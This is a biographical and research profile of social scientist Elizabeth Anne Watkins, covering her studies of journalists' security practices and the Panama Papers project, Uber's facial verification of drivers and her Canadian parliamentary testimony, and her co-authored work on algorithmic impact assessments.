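# Elizabeth Anne Watkins: career and research from Columbia to Intel Labs

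## Her training, her posts and her research on journalists' information security

Elizabeth Anne Watkins is a social scientist who studies how people work with security tools, facial verification and artificial intelligence, and how to hold organisations accountable for such systems. She studied video art as an undergraduate at the University of California, Irvine, then took a Master of Science in Art, Culture and Technology at MIT. According to *Elizabeth Anne Watkins, PhD*, a profile in the business directory The Org, she held a research post at Harvard Business School from 2013 to 2015 and began her doctorate at Columbia University in 2015. The sociologist David Stark supervised the doctorate, which she finished in 2021 with a thesis on facial recognition in managing workers. She also became an affiliate of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and co-wrote reports on assessing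 algorithms.

By 21 September 2021 she was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton. The notice of a seminar she gave that day, Princeton University's *In the Pre-Evening Light it Sees So Little*, lists her in the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) and the Human-Computer Interaction group. She was the first person to hold both appointments, according to her biography on Data & Society's page *Elizabeth Anne Watkins*. She left for Intel Labs, the chipmaker's research arm, in August 2022, by her own account in a podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review. Her employee account on Intel's community site dates from that November.

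The biographies that describe her as a research scientist in the social science of AI at Intel Labs are undated. Her latest dated work in the online publication list *Elizabeth Anne Watkins* is a June 2025 paper on generative AI in integrated-circuit design. The topic fits the Intel post, but the list does not record employers, so it does not show whether she still holds the post.

### From a failed installation to a research project

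Watkins takes a sociotechnical approach, studying a technology and the people, rules and organisations around it as one system. On this view, judging an encryption program means considering its code as well as whether the editor has a key, whether a source will put up with the delay, and who helps when a reporter loses a phone. She mainly uses semi-structured interviews, which follow a prepared list of topics but leave room to pursue what the person says. Such interviews are good at bringing out people's reasons, but the samples are small and seldom random, so she has also used surveys to establish how common a practice is.

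Watkins knew nothing about security when she started. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that her adviser arranged an interview for her with a project on journalists' security and privacy. The night before, she tried to teach herself PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email. PGP gives each user a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it. Watkins could not work out from the website why she had to download a key that was also stored in a database and appeared on her emails. She told the project's leader, Susan McGregor of Columbia Journalism School, that the job was not for her. McGregor thought the failure made her perfect for it, because the project was trying to find out why people struggle to use such tools at work.

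An earlier study interviewed 15 journalists in the United States and France. About a third used encryption to talk to sources or protect notes, while a majority kept or shared material on services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, according to the University of Washington's report *Computer security tools for journalists lacking in a post-Snowden world* (2015). The group Watkins joined also included the computer scientists Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington and Kelly Caine and Mahdi Nasrullah Al-Ameen of Clemson University.

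### "Sensitive" stories and ordinary attacks

In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2014, most investigative journalists said they believed that the American government had collected data about their communications, but about 62 per cent had not changed how they communicated with sources since Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013. Researchers in usable security, the study of why people do or do not use protective tools, tended to blame the tools or the users. In *Security by Obscurity* (2016), McGregor and Watkins objected that neither explanation accounts for journalists who see no need for protection, and they looked instead at journalists' mental models.

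A mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to make decisions. It usually combines some idea of how the system works with expectations about how it will behave in a given case. A mental model can be useful without being accurate. For example, almost nobody knows how Google ranks pages, but people still find what they want with it. A crude model of security might therefore be good enough for a journalist, provided that it includes the real dangers.

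McGregor and Watkins interviewed 15 journalists and 7 editors, all full-time employees of well-regarded news organisations and eight of them based in Europe. They analysed the transcripts by grounded theory, first labelling passages in words close to the speaker's own and then grouping the labels into themes. More than half of the interviewees judged the need for precautions by how "sensitive" a story, subject, source or place was. One thought security technology would be useful on the national security beat but said, "I write about domestic social problems, education, crime, poverty." Reporters on sensitive beats made the same distinction, as did editors, although the editors knew of incidents that did not fit it. The researchers found no difference by technical expertise or investigative experience, though with 22 interviewees they could have detected only a large one.

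They used the term "security by obscurity" for this belief that obscure journalists need no protection because no powerful actor cares about their work. They knowingly departed from the term's meaning in computer science, where it refers to protecting a system by keeping its details secret.

Sensitivity depends on how much a government might want to read a reporter's notes, but many attacks have other motives. In spearphishing, an attacker sends an email that appears to come from a friend or colleague. The target can be anyone with an address at the organisation, including the education reporter. Spearphishing was documented or suspected in the hacks of VICE, Forbes and the Associated Press's Twitter account. Malicious advertising is even less selective. Attackers who breach an advertising platform can spread infected advertisements to hundreds of news sites, and those sites' own staff are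 among the readers.

This is evidence against the belief that a journalist's beat determines whether anyone will attack, but weaker evidence against the belief that it determines how much harm an attack can do. McGregor and Watkins acknowledge that the consequences had so far been most severe in national security work, where Jeffrey Sterling and Stephen Jin-Woo Kim, whom prosecutors identified as journalists' sources, received prison sentences. It is reasonable for a reporter to save the most laborious precautions for such stories, but a mistake to take none for the rest.

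The model survives partly because the press covers leak prosecutions in detail, while news organisations rarely describe how they were phished. It also survives because only a handful of the 22 could give a coherent account of how digital communication works. One had begun to replace Dropbox with a USB stick and admitted to having "no idea how safe that is". The great majority fell back on meeting in person, which everybody understands. McGregor and Watkins concluded that journalists needed better training in how the systems work. The team's next large case suggested a different remedy.

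### The Panama Papers

On 3 April 2016 dozens of news organisations began publishing stories based on more than 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm whose clients used offshore funds. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a non-profit with a staff of twelve, had coordinated nearly 400 journalists for about a year and kept the project secret. In *When the Weakest Link is Strong*, McGregor, Watkins and colleagues (2017) treated the project as a success and studied the reasons for it. Security researchers mostly study failures, and often call the user the weakest link.

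They used a survey and interviews. ICIJ had surveyed its outside contributors in July and August 2016, and 118 of the 354 replied, from 58 countries. Around the turn of the year, McGregor interviewed four ICIJ managers, two technical and two editorial, and the journalist who had first received the leak. Watkins and Caine analysed the data, and Watkins and Al-Ameen reviewed the earlier research.

The contributors were not security experts, though some had experience with the tools. Before the project, 47 per cent had never used PGP or never heard of it, and the same was true of 45 per cent for two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. But 42 per cent had used two-factor login frequently, and a quarter had used PGP frequently. On a scale from 1 ("super easy") to 7 ("extremely hard"), they rated the difficulty of complying with ICIJ's requirements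 at 3.13 on average. That is surprisingly low for rules that included PGP, which has a long record of confusing users. Sixty-three per cent chose a number on the easy side, and 10 per cent chose 6 or 7.

McGregor and colleagues explain it first by the journalists' need for the systems behind the login. ICIJ had put the documents on a central server with a search tool called Blacklight, and had built a forum, the I-Hub, where contributors shared discoveries. A third system, Linkurious, drew graphs of the connections between people and companies. Each required two-factor login at every visit. Employees usually look for ways around security rules that hinder their work, but the journalists accepted this one because they had no other way to reach the material. Among them, 83 per cent called ICIJ's data service essential, and 64 per cent used Blacklight daily in the three months before publication.

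The project also required contributors to use PGP. One interviewee said "It was not a choice", because a contributor without a key got no access to the forum. Once everyone had a key, the core team could encrypt everything about the project, down to a message about meeting at nine. A journalist who encrypts every message never has to decide which ones are sensitive. The faulty judgement that McGregor and Watkins had found in newsrooms therefore could not leave a sensitive message unencrypted, and contributors did not have to acquire a better mental model first.

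ICIJ also made the rules easier to follow. For the second login step, its technicians tried virtual machines, which they found too complex, then browser extensions, which they judged insecure, before settling on a smartphone app. ICIJ bought and set up phones for some journalists who lacked a suitable one. A support team helped people make keys and restore logins, and the developers added features users requested, notably a batch search that four of the five interviewees singled out as valuable.

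The last factor was trust. The core group consisted of ICIJ members, whom existing members had vouched for, and a member who brought in a colleague was responsible for that colleague's conduct. Editors repeated in their notes that one person's slip could destroy a year of everybody's work. The I-Hub showed contributors' faces and let them "like" a discovery, which one editor thought helped people in different countries feel like a team. But, as the researchers recognise, a journalist who broke the rules also risked exclusion from the next big leak.

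ICIJ wrote the survey and ran it some months after the Panama Papers project had succeeded, and two thirds of the contributors did not respond. Those who found the logins intolerable may well be over-represented among the contributors who didn't respond. Respondents could stay anonymous, but anyone hoping for another invitation had some reason to give favourable ratings. The ratings therefore show that many contributors coped, but they are weak evidence of how the whole group felt. *Panama Papers a ‘notable security success’*, ICIJ's own account of the study, slightly overstates the achievement by describing the journalists as "mostly" new to PGP and two-factor login, when the figures it cites are just under half.

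The order of events also weakens the argument that PGP in particular kept the project secret. At first, contributors could receive password resets through HushMail, an easier encrypted email service that ICIJ's staff came to distrust, and unencrypted notifications could include summaries of forum threads. ICIJ tightened both practices only after publication, and the rule that nobody got login details without a PGP key was in force by the summer of 2016. The strictest form of the rule therefore cannot explain why the project stayed secret until April. Two-factor login, central control of the documents and the contributors' loyalty are better explanations, but McGregor and colleagues studied a single case with no comparison, so they could not say which factors were necessary.

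ICIJ's threat model, its list of the adversaries it meant to guard against, covered the companies, criminals and politicians whom the documents implicated. It left out governments because ICIJ reasoned that they stood to recover lost taxes. That assumption helped make it acceptable to store the files on Amazon's cloud. A newsroom holding a leak from an intelligence agency could not assume the same, so the case does not show that similar measures would protect it.

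Contributors' own computers were another security gap. ICIJ advised people to keep local files in hidden encrypted volumes and to avoid outside tools such as Google Translate, but the researchers knew of no check on whether anyone complied. Monitoring was also limited. Before publication, ICIJ noticed odd requests from one partner's computer. The requests stopped when the partner changed machines, and nobody established the cause.

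Years later Watkins told MIT Sloan Management Review of the Panama Papers journalists, "Never once did they have a breach." The paper she co-wrote is more cautious. The five interviewees knew of no breach, but McGregor and colleagues state that a capable attacker could have got in without ICIJ noticing. They also record two incidents after publication that exposed the secret web addresses of ICIJ's systems. ICIJ had been relying on what computer scientists call security by obscurity. In one incident, a partner organisation showed the addresses on television, and ICIJ had to disconnect everyone and move the systems. The addresses gave no access to documents, but they gave a target to anyone who wanted to knock the servers offline. Watkins's remark therefore does not contradict the record, but it turns "no known breach" into "no breach", and ICIJ's monitoring was too limited to support the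 stronger claim.

### Ordinary newsrooms, and beyond them

ICIJ could shut a journalist out of the story of the year, a power few editors have. The same research collaboration also studied newsrooms where journalists work autonomously and by habit. According to Watkins and Anderson's *Managing Journalistic Innovation and Source Security* (2019), *Would You Slack That?* (2017), whose title refers to the workplace chat service Slack, dealt with how journalists handle their security concerns about platforms that outside companies own. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Executive Summary* of a separate report on newsroom security, a shared habit of using such a platform makes a newsroom more vulnerable if the staff do not understand how it transmits and stores what they write.

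Watkins, Al-Ameen and colleagues (2017), in *Creative and Set in Their Ways*, borrowed the idea of sensemaking from organisation theory, where it means how people at work arrive at an account of what is going on. They interviewed journalists and found that sensemaking about security was mostly fragmented, so colleagues in one organisation did not share an account. They thought this was hazardous because organisation theorists associate fragmented sensemaking with scattered, misaligned behaviour, and in a network one person's lapse exposes the others. In the Panama Papers project, by contrast, ICIJ supplied a single account of the danger and repeated it constantly.

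In their chapter, Watkins and C. W. Anderson, a journalism scholar then at the University of Leeds, ask why newsrooms leave their security practices fragmented. Reporters depend on sources and will not burden them; one said he would "never impose any kind of burden on a source". Editors worry most about reputation, which security measures inside a newsroom don't improve because rivals can't see them. Watkins and Anderson argue that SecureDrop, a system for sending material to newsrooms anonymously, spread because it was visible. The New Yorker launched a version in May 2013, and the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times followed. When Canada's Globe and Mail adopted it in 2015, its announcement named prestigious earlier users. The announcements are decent evidence that publishers wanted to be associated with prestigious peers, but weaker evidence that imitation drove the decision,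 since a newsroom that only wanted safer tips would also have had good reason to mention those names.

By 2019 Watkins had extended the argument beyond newsrooms. In *Entanglements and Exploits*, written with two researchers at Data & Society, Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019) proposed a framework called sociotechnical security. Older frameworks begin by naming the thing to protect, typically a state or an information system with a clear boundary, and treat an attack as a threat to that thing. This approach misses attacks on social media that cross no such boundary. People can, for instance, flood someone with abuse through a platform's ordinary reply function while its servers work as designed. Goerzen, Watkins and Lim therefore made the communities that take part in a system the object of protection, and looked for threats in the interplay between its technical and social parts. The paper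 is exploratory and does not test how well this analysis works. Under its framework, the victims of a security failure can include people harmed by using a system that is secure for its owner.

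## Facial verification of ride-hail drivers

For her doctorate, Watkins studied a security system that mainly burdens the people who have to use it. Uber's Real-Time ID Check requires drivers to photograph their own faces to prove who they are. Uber introduced the check in the United States in 2016 and in India in 2017, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Uber’s Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022), an investigation for MIT Technology Review by the journalist Varsha Bansal.

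The check is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or suspend workers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed the research on such software as a contest over control, in which managers adopt technology to get more value from labour and workers resist. A ride-hail driver cannot take passengers if the app does not accept her face, and she may have no manager to argue with.

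### How a platform checks a face

The app asks the driver for a selfie, sometimes several times a day. Software locates the face, converts it into a set of points and compares these with the photograph on file. Two pictures of one person are never identical, so the software measures how similar they are, and someone has to set the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold rejects more genuine drivers but admits fewer impostors.

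In 2022 Uber used Microsoft's commercial Face API for this step. Jernej Kavka, a consultant with access to the service, told Bansal that a heavy beard can hide the position of the chin, and that poor light or a low-contrast camera makes it hard for the computer to find edges. Poor light can therefore cause a driver who passed an earlier check to fail a later one.

The driver keeps working if the faces match, and Uber says human reviewers look at the pictures and decide if they don't. Drivers see only that the app has rejected the photograph. They try again, or are locked out and wait for the company to restore the account.

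Watkins calls the check on drivers facial verification. In 2022 she told the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons that it is a one-to-one match between the face in front of the camera and the face already on the account, as when an iPhone unlocks. In that testimony, she used "facial recognition" to mean a one-to-many search, which picks individuals out of a camera feed, usually without their knowledge. The two fail in different ways. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. A search for one face in a database of 100,000 people would then produce about ten wrong people, any of whom the police might question. The check on a driver makes only one comparison, and it harms an honest driver when it fails to match her face to the one on her account.

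### The work of being recognised

Watkins's 2021 thesis, *The Polysemia of Recognition*, examined what happens when a company puts facial recognition software into daily use, which she called the last mile of computer vision. A polysemous word has several meanings, and "recognition" can mean a software match or acknowledgement by other people. Researchers had paid more attention to bias in datasets and models than to the places where people meet the camera. Watkins interviewed workers and analysed an online community where they discussed the verification check, according to the abstract of her 2021 seminar at Princeton CITP.

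In the first paper from this work, *Took a Pic and Got Declined, Vexed and Perplexed* (2020), Watkins found that the system tended to malfunction when conditions varied and that drivers then got little help from the company. She wrote that "accountability for identity verification is shifted to the workers". A driver whose phone has a poor camera, for example, has to deal with the consequences of a system someone else chose. Her 2021 workshop paper, *The Tension Between Information Justice and Security*, examined people's perceptions of how facial recognition targets them. She returned to gig workers in *Face Work* (2023), by then using "facial verification" instead of "facial recognition" in her titles.

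The finding she stressed most in public is that drivers have to work to get the system to recognise them. Some photograph themselves repeatedly until it accepts a picture. Some have got out of their cars in dark parking lots and crouched in front of the headlights to get enough light. Others visit a customer service centre and wait hours or days for a person to correct the error. Drivers also told her they worried about how long the company kept their facial data, where it kept the data and who else received it.

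That last case is central to her argument about safety. Uber presents the check as protection, but it can require a driver to stop near fast traffic, or to stand alone at night in a place she would otherwise have driven through. A driver who refuses loses the income. Santosh Kumar, an Uber driver in Hyderabad, similarly told Bansal that he had to pull over and stand under a streetlight for evening selfies. Privacy International's *Pa's story* describes a British driver, Pa, whose requests rose from one a week to as many as three a day. He said that they arrived even while he was driving and hid the information on his screen until he had parked and sent a picture. Uber replied that the app does not show the check if speed data suggest that the car is moving, but the two accounts could both be true if the requests appeared while he was stopped at a red light.

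These accounts show that the danger exists, but nobody has measured how much the check adds to the ordinary risks of the job. For the job as a whole, more than a third of the platform workers who answered a survey by Human Rights Watch (2025) reported at least one car accident at work, and about a quarter reported work-related injuries.

*The Work to Make Facial Recognition Work* (Greiffenhagen, Xu and Reeves, 2022) supports the point about work with video rather than people's memories. The researchers filmed guests at the check-in kiosks of three largely unstaffed hotels in China, collecting 78 hours of video over fifteen months. The kiosks told guests to close their eyes, shake their heads and open their mouths. Guests prepared their faces in advance and adjusted them when the machine failed to respond, which the researchers call "self-disciplining work". They also observe that people can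 repair a failed verification on the spot, whereas someone misidentified by a hidden camera can do little at that moment. This is mostly an advantage for hotel guests, who are indoors and many of whom had come for the novelty of a robotic hotel. It becomes a burden for a driver who has to make the repair at a roadside, with a day's pay depending on it.

### Her evidence to the Canadian Parliament

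Speaking in a personal capacity, Watkins told the Canadian committee that police use of facial recognition was under growing oversight, while companies used facial verification on Uber drivers, Amazon delivery drivers and home health care workers with too little regulation. She called a moratorium "the only morally appropriate regulatory response". Until one was in place, she wanted lawmakers to make companies publish the data behind their fraud claims and carry out algorithmic impact assessments in consultation with marginalised groups. She also proposed giving workers other ways to prove their identity, so that nobody would lose their livelihood because a camera could not read their face or surroundings.

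The Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics heard 33 witnesses and reported that October. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), quotes Watkins's definition of verification in full and cites her view that such technology is not accurate enough for uses where lives and livelihoods are at stake. The committee recommended a moratorium on facial recognition technology in Canada. According to the committee's summary, most witnesses had asked for one, so the recommendation is weak evidence of her particular influence.

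The ETHI Committee's report followed her definition more closely than her distinction between facial verification and facial recognition. The committee's inquiry grew out of the case of Clearview AI, which collected images of people without their consent and whose technology Canada's federal police had used. In discussing drivers, the committee reported her as saying that companies use facial *recognition* on them. However, its report treats one-to-one matching as a form of facial recognition technology, so a moratorium as broad as the one in its summary would cover drivers' selfies.

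It would also cover phones. Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that unlocking a phone with one's face may pose relatively little privacy risk if the phone has suitable protections. Uber uses the same kind of matching, but when a match fails, a phone's owner can type in a code, while a driver stops earning. This supports Watkins's view that regulators should consider where a company uses the technology as well as how it works.

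### Uber's reasons and its human reviewers

Uber introduced facial verification to stop drivers from sharing accounts. A person who borrows an account may have no licence, insurance or background check, and the passenger has no way of knowing. Joe Sullivan, then the company's chief security officer, said in 2017 that the verification also protected drivers from account takeovers.

London's transport regulator, Transport for London, refused Uber a new licence after it emerged that drivers with fake identities had made at least 14,000 journeys, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber shouldn’t be forced to improve safety using facial recognition*. Uber appealed and won a licence for 18 months instead of the usual five years. Biometric Update's *Uber faces more challenges over its face biometric driver ID system* reported that Uber linked the selfie check to the regulator's demands, but the regulator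 said it had not required the system. Watkins asked the Canadian committee who gets to be safe and who carries the burden of achieving that safety. Any answer has to include the passenger who gets into a stranger's car. The 14,000 journeys show why Uber needed some identity check, but they do not show that the selfie check reduced fraud or that a less burdensome check would have failed.

The company responds to complaints about errors by saying that people make the final decision. It told MIT Technology Review that drivers cannot be deactivated on the basis of facial recognition alone, and that at least two people review each flagged photo in a process that takes less than 25 seconds. It told Privacy International that there are three reviewers, and that a majority must agree that the photos don't match before it restricts an account.

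Drivers' experiences seem inconsistent with Uber's description of the process. Adnan Taqi, who drives in Mumbai, said a selfie taken at dusk got him locked out for 48 hours and another, taken when he had not shaved for some days, got him locked out for a week. When he called the help line, staff kept telling him the server was down. Pa lost his account after Uber alleged that he had let somebody else use it. He asked for a human to compare the pictures and said Uber never gave him that option. Perhaps reviewers had already looked at his photographs and judged them wrongly. Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York, warned the Canadian committee that people also make mistakes in recognising faces. Human review protects drivers only if the reviewers are accurate and drivers can challenge their decisions, and Uber's description of the procedure does not establish either.

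Drivers can also be wrong about why they were locked out. They know that the app rejected their selfie but cannot see whether software, a reviewer or an unrelated complaint closed the account. MIT Technology Review removed an anecdote about one driver from the opening of its article after Uber responded.

In Britain the dispute was about race. In 2021 at least 35 drivers claimed that Uber had wrongly terminated their accounts, and the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain blamed a "racist algorithm". Uber acknowledged that the technology had historically worked worse on darker skin, but said its internal tests found no sign that it flagged darker-skinned drivers more often. Pa later won a settlement from the company, but that does not establish that the software was biased. Much of the general research that people cite in this argument doesn't either. The American standards institute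 NIST, for example, found that algorithms developed in the United States produced more false positives, in which the software matches two different people, for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The drivers were complaining about false negatives, in which the software fails to recognise the right driver.

An audit by Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain is more relevant. They ran four commercial tools on photographs of 32,184 Indian election candidates. Microsoft's did worst, failing to detect a face in more than 1,000 of them. But they tested whether the software could find a face, which is only the first step of verification, and they did not use drivers' selfies.

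Uber also said that drivers in Britain and the European Union can choose human reviewers over the software. This is close to the interim measure Watkins recommended, and it suggests that an alternative is practical. The evidence supports that measure better than it supports a moratorium. Drivers who fail the check need another way to prove who they are, but justifying a ban on the check for everyone would also require knowing how much fraud it prevents.

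### How often the check fails

The forum posts and interviews behind Watkins's cases are good evidence of the harms that can occur and how drivers respond, but they cannot give an error rate. People seldom post about a selfie unless the app rejects it, so a researcher reading the forum does not know how many checks went smoothly.

Bansal surveyed 150 Uber drivers in five Indian cities to find out how common lockouts were. About half said that a problem with their selfie had locked them out, temporarily or permanently. She explained her method in the Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Impact of Facial Recognition on Uber Drivers* (2023). She had wanted a random sample but could not get one. Messages in drivers' chat groups brought one or two replies, and Uber representatives stopped her from talking to drivers at Bangalore airport. She relied instead on phone numbers, journalism students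 and union leaders who passed on the survey link. She received roughly 250 responses and discarded duplicates, those from drivers for other companies, and reports of lockouts unrelated to faces. Removing the unrelated lockouts guards against overcounting, but recruiting through unions makes it more likely, because drivers with a grievance have more reason to be in touch with a union and to answer.

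Even a perfect sample would have measured the share of drivers who had *ever* been locked out, not the share of checks that fail. If each driver faced 300 checks, and each check had the same 0.23 per cent chance of wrongly locking the driver out, half of all drivers would be locked out at least once, since 0.9977 multiplied by itself 300 times is about one half. At 0.1 per cent, the error rate that Nestor Maslej of Stanford University gave the Canadian committee for the best systems of 2021, about a quarter would. These figures are illustrations, because real errors probably cluster on particular faces, phones and times of day. But a company can truthfully call its software more than 99 per cent accurate even when a large share of its drivers have lost work because of it.

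More recent American evidence concerns deactivation in general. The Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* reports a survey of 727 drivers, but platforms had deactivated all of them within the previous five years, so the survey can't show how common deactivation is. *FareShare* (2025) describes software that helps a drivers' union estimate the wages its members lose through wrongful deactivation and prepare reports for arbitration. In a three-month trial, 178 accounts signed up. The union evidently handles enough appeals to need such a tool, but the sign-ups don't show how many drivers lost their accounts or how many lost them over a photograph. Uber could show how often its photo checks wrongly flag drivers by publishing how many selfies its software flags and how many of those decisions its reviewers and appeals staff reverse. Watkins had asked the Canadian committee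 to make companies publish the evidence for their fraud claims, and that disclosure could include these figures.

### Organisers and competitors

Drivers on a forum can swap advice about lighting with little risk. In 2022 Watkins published two studies of work in which sharing information is riskier. *Weaving Privacy and Power* concerns the privacy practices of labour organisers in the American technology industry. During the Panama Papers project, the organisation that ran the journalists' systems was on their side. Labour organisers, by contrast, have to reach colleagues who may be using accounts and devices controlled by their employer, which may be the party the organisers need to keep out.

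*“Have you learned your lesson?”* (2022) is about communities of practice under algorithmic competition. Members of these communities learn a job by sharing what they know. When a platform's software ranks workers against one another, a member who shares a useful trick may help a rival overtake her.

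## Algorithmic impact assessments at Data &amp; Society

Watkins had co-written three publications about algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) before she asked Canadian legislators in 2022 to require them. In an AIA, an organisation documents the likely effects of an automated system so that others can judge and act on them. The idea comes from fields such as environmental law, where a developer may have to describe how a gas field will affect the land before drilling.

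The work was part of Data & Society's AI on the Ground initiative, which studies how AI systems work once people use them in places such as hospitals and offices. Watkins, an affiliate, wrote the publications with Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, and Madeleine Clare Elish, a former programme director there who had moved to Google.

Watkins developed these ideas with colleagues. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) states that all five authors contributed equally. Watkins was the lead author of a shorter paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021), which made six observations about the method. Data & Society's report *Assembling Accountability* (2021), the longest of the three publications, lists her second.

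### Impacts and harms

All three start from the definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. For example, an energy company that wants to drill is an actor, and the agency that can refuse its permit is a forum. A software company that audits itself and then decides what to do about the results is not accountable in this sense, even if the audit is honest.

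The forum judges a project by its estimated impacts. An environmental assessment estimates how polluted a river will be with a project and without it, and the difference is the impact. A harm is what people suffer as a result, such as an illness or a crop they can't eat. The assessment doesn't measure harms directly. Metcalf and colleagues point out that tracing a child's trouble learning to a toxin in groundwater takes a chemist, a clinician and a developmental psychologist. With hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that somebody unfairly misses out on a job.

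An impact is a measure that people have agreed to use in place of a harm. Institutions need such measures because they can't easily compare thousands of individual harms. However, the measure can improve while the harm continues.

The choice of measure also affects who has to answer for the harm. Suppose Uber had to assess the facial verification that locks drivers out. If it measured the impact by the software's error rate, the supplier could answer by improving the software, but if it measured drivers' lost wages, Uber would also have to answer for slow appeals. Metcalf and colleagues call this co-construction. People decide at the same time what counts as an impact and who is responsible for it, and more powerful parties have more influence over both decisions.

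An error rate would not measure some harms. Data & Society describes a "specification dilemma", in which a system can do harm by failing to work as specified or by working exactly as specified. A false facial recognition match can put an innocent person in jail, but even a perfectly accurate system can frighten people away from a demonstration.

### Ten components of an assessment

The group compared five established kinds of assessment (environmental, fiscal, human rights, data protection and privacy) and found ten components common to all of them. One of the report's examples is Anadarko Petroleum, which in 2014 wanted to build dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of Wyoming.

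| Component | What it settles | The Wyoming wells |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Why anyone has to comply | The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and other environmental rules |
| Actor and forum | Who explains and who judges | Anadarko explained; the federal Bureau of Land Management judged |
| Catalysing event | What triggers the assessment | A plan to build on federal land |
| Time frame | When it happens | Before the bureau decided on a permit |
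| Public access | Who can read it | The bureau published the impact statement |
| Public consultation | Who can contribute | Anyone could comment on the plan or the statement |
| Method | How assessors predict effects | Field surveys, and comparison with a smaller project and with no project |
| Assessors | Who does the work | Big Horn Environmental Consultants, a firm Anadarko hired |
| Impacts | What they measure | Effects on air, soil, water, wildlife and historic remains, each with a grade for severity |
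| Harms and redress | What people may suffer and what follows | Steps to limit damage where possible, and a record of permanent damage elsewhere |

Anadarko chose and paid the assessors, an obvious conflict of interest, but a separate agency examined their work and could have refused the permit. Human rights assessments usually lack that check. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its part in the violence in Myanmar, which more than half a million Rohingya had fled. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and reported effects on rights such as security and privacy. According to Data & Society, their report did not contain the word "refugee" or a synonym for it. No outside body could make Facebook act on the findings.

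Privacy assessments show that publication isn't enough either. American federal agencies must publish theirs, but they assess themselves, and the documents are often too technical for the public to understand. European data protection law provides stronger oversight because an authority can demand the assessment and impose fines, but companies may keep the document from the public.

The environmental procedure does best in this comparison, though its record is worse than the Wyoming example suggests. Data & Society cites research on assessments that overlooked the people living closest to dangerous sites, many of them in minority communities, so even a procedure with all ten components can leave out the people most at risk.

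### Six observations

Watkins and colleagues drew six observations from the same comparison. One is that it is not obvious what counts as an impact. Landlords and insurers now use credit scores, so an assessment limited to lending would miss many of the scores' effects. Another is that timing matters, because an assessment before launch can still change the design, while a later one can find effects nobody predicted.

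Assessments also shape how institutions deal with one another. In an environmental assessment, campaigners and developers oppose each other before an agency, whereas a human rights assessment is typically a service that consultants sell to a company. Inviting public comments does not make an organisation accountable to the public, since it may be free to ignore the comments.

Finding a harm doesn't oblige anyone to repair it, and a cost-benefit calculation can excuse severe harm to a few people because many others gain a little. More hopefully, assessors have to consider how the world would look without the project, which gives people who otherwise have little power a chance to argue for a different design or for no system at all.

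The paper does not recommend a particular procedure, and it acknowledges that there was little evidence on whether AIAs would work or were even desirable.

### When the company controls the assessment

Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar who has written in favour of AIAs, warned that a system relying on companies' good faith has "strong potential to be undermined" by private-sector incentives (quoted in Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022, *A relationship and not a thing*). The developer understands the software best and inevitably does most of the measuring, so it can choose which effects to record. It may also prefer not to look for dangers, because a company can be liable for those it knew about. Over time, the regulator may come to accept the company's idea of compliance, making the assessment a formality.

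Canada's experience supports the objection. Its Treasury Board requires federal agencies to complete an AIA for automated decision systems through an online questionnaire that produces a risk score. Critics noted that the yes-or-no answers don't show how officials reached them. The defence department decided it did not have to submit an assessment for a tool meant to increase diversity in hiring, because the tool did not make the final decision. The same doubt applies in principle to any company that assesses itself, including Watkins's later employer Intel, which has an internal ethical impact assessment.

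Metcalf and colleagues accept most of this. They reply, partly using Selbst's own argument, that even an imperfect duty makes developers think about consequences before a system becomes expensive to change. Their larger answer is to add a third party, the public, to judge the forum that judges the actor. The public would do this mainly through the courts, with people able to read the assessment and sue if the regulator has accepted a poor one.

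Watkins was the last of five authors on this paper, after Emnet Tafesse of Data & Society. The paper marks only the first three, Metcalf, Moss and Singh, as equal contributors.

### Courts as a place to define harm

The same five published a revised version, *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, in 2023, when Watkins was at Intel Labs. They call American courts both the main route to redress for algorithmic harms and the main obstacle to it.

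NEPA is again their model. Opponents of a development may be unable to sue the developer before being injured, but they can sue the agency that accepted the developer's assessment. They may argue that the assessment left out an impact, measured one badly or ignored a less harmful design. The judge often considers whether the agency followed a proper scientific procedure, without having to settle how much damage the project will do.

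Such lawsuits can change what an assessment has to measure. Communities that already lived with heavy pollution sued over environmental racism, and their pressure contributed to an executive order directing agencies to consider environmental justice. This is the best argument for involving courts, because a regulator and a developer working alone might never have added that harm to the list of impacts.

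President Trump reversed that gain when he revoked the order in January 2025. That May, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on environmental assessments, so the courts are now a weaker check than when Metcalf and colleagues wrote.

Someone harmed by an algorithm also faces obstacles that a pipeline's opponents don't, including a lack of documents. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video makers sued YouTube for restricting their videos. As evidence, they cited Timnit Gebru, a researcher who they said had lost her job at Google after complaining about biased filtering tools. The court replied that it had no way of knowing whether YouTube used the same tools, something the plaintiffs, as outsiders, could hardly have found out.

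Expert evidence is another difficulty because specialists still disagree about how to measure the effects of algorithms. Federal judges ask whether a technique has a known error rate and whether specialists generally accept it.

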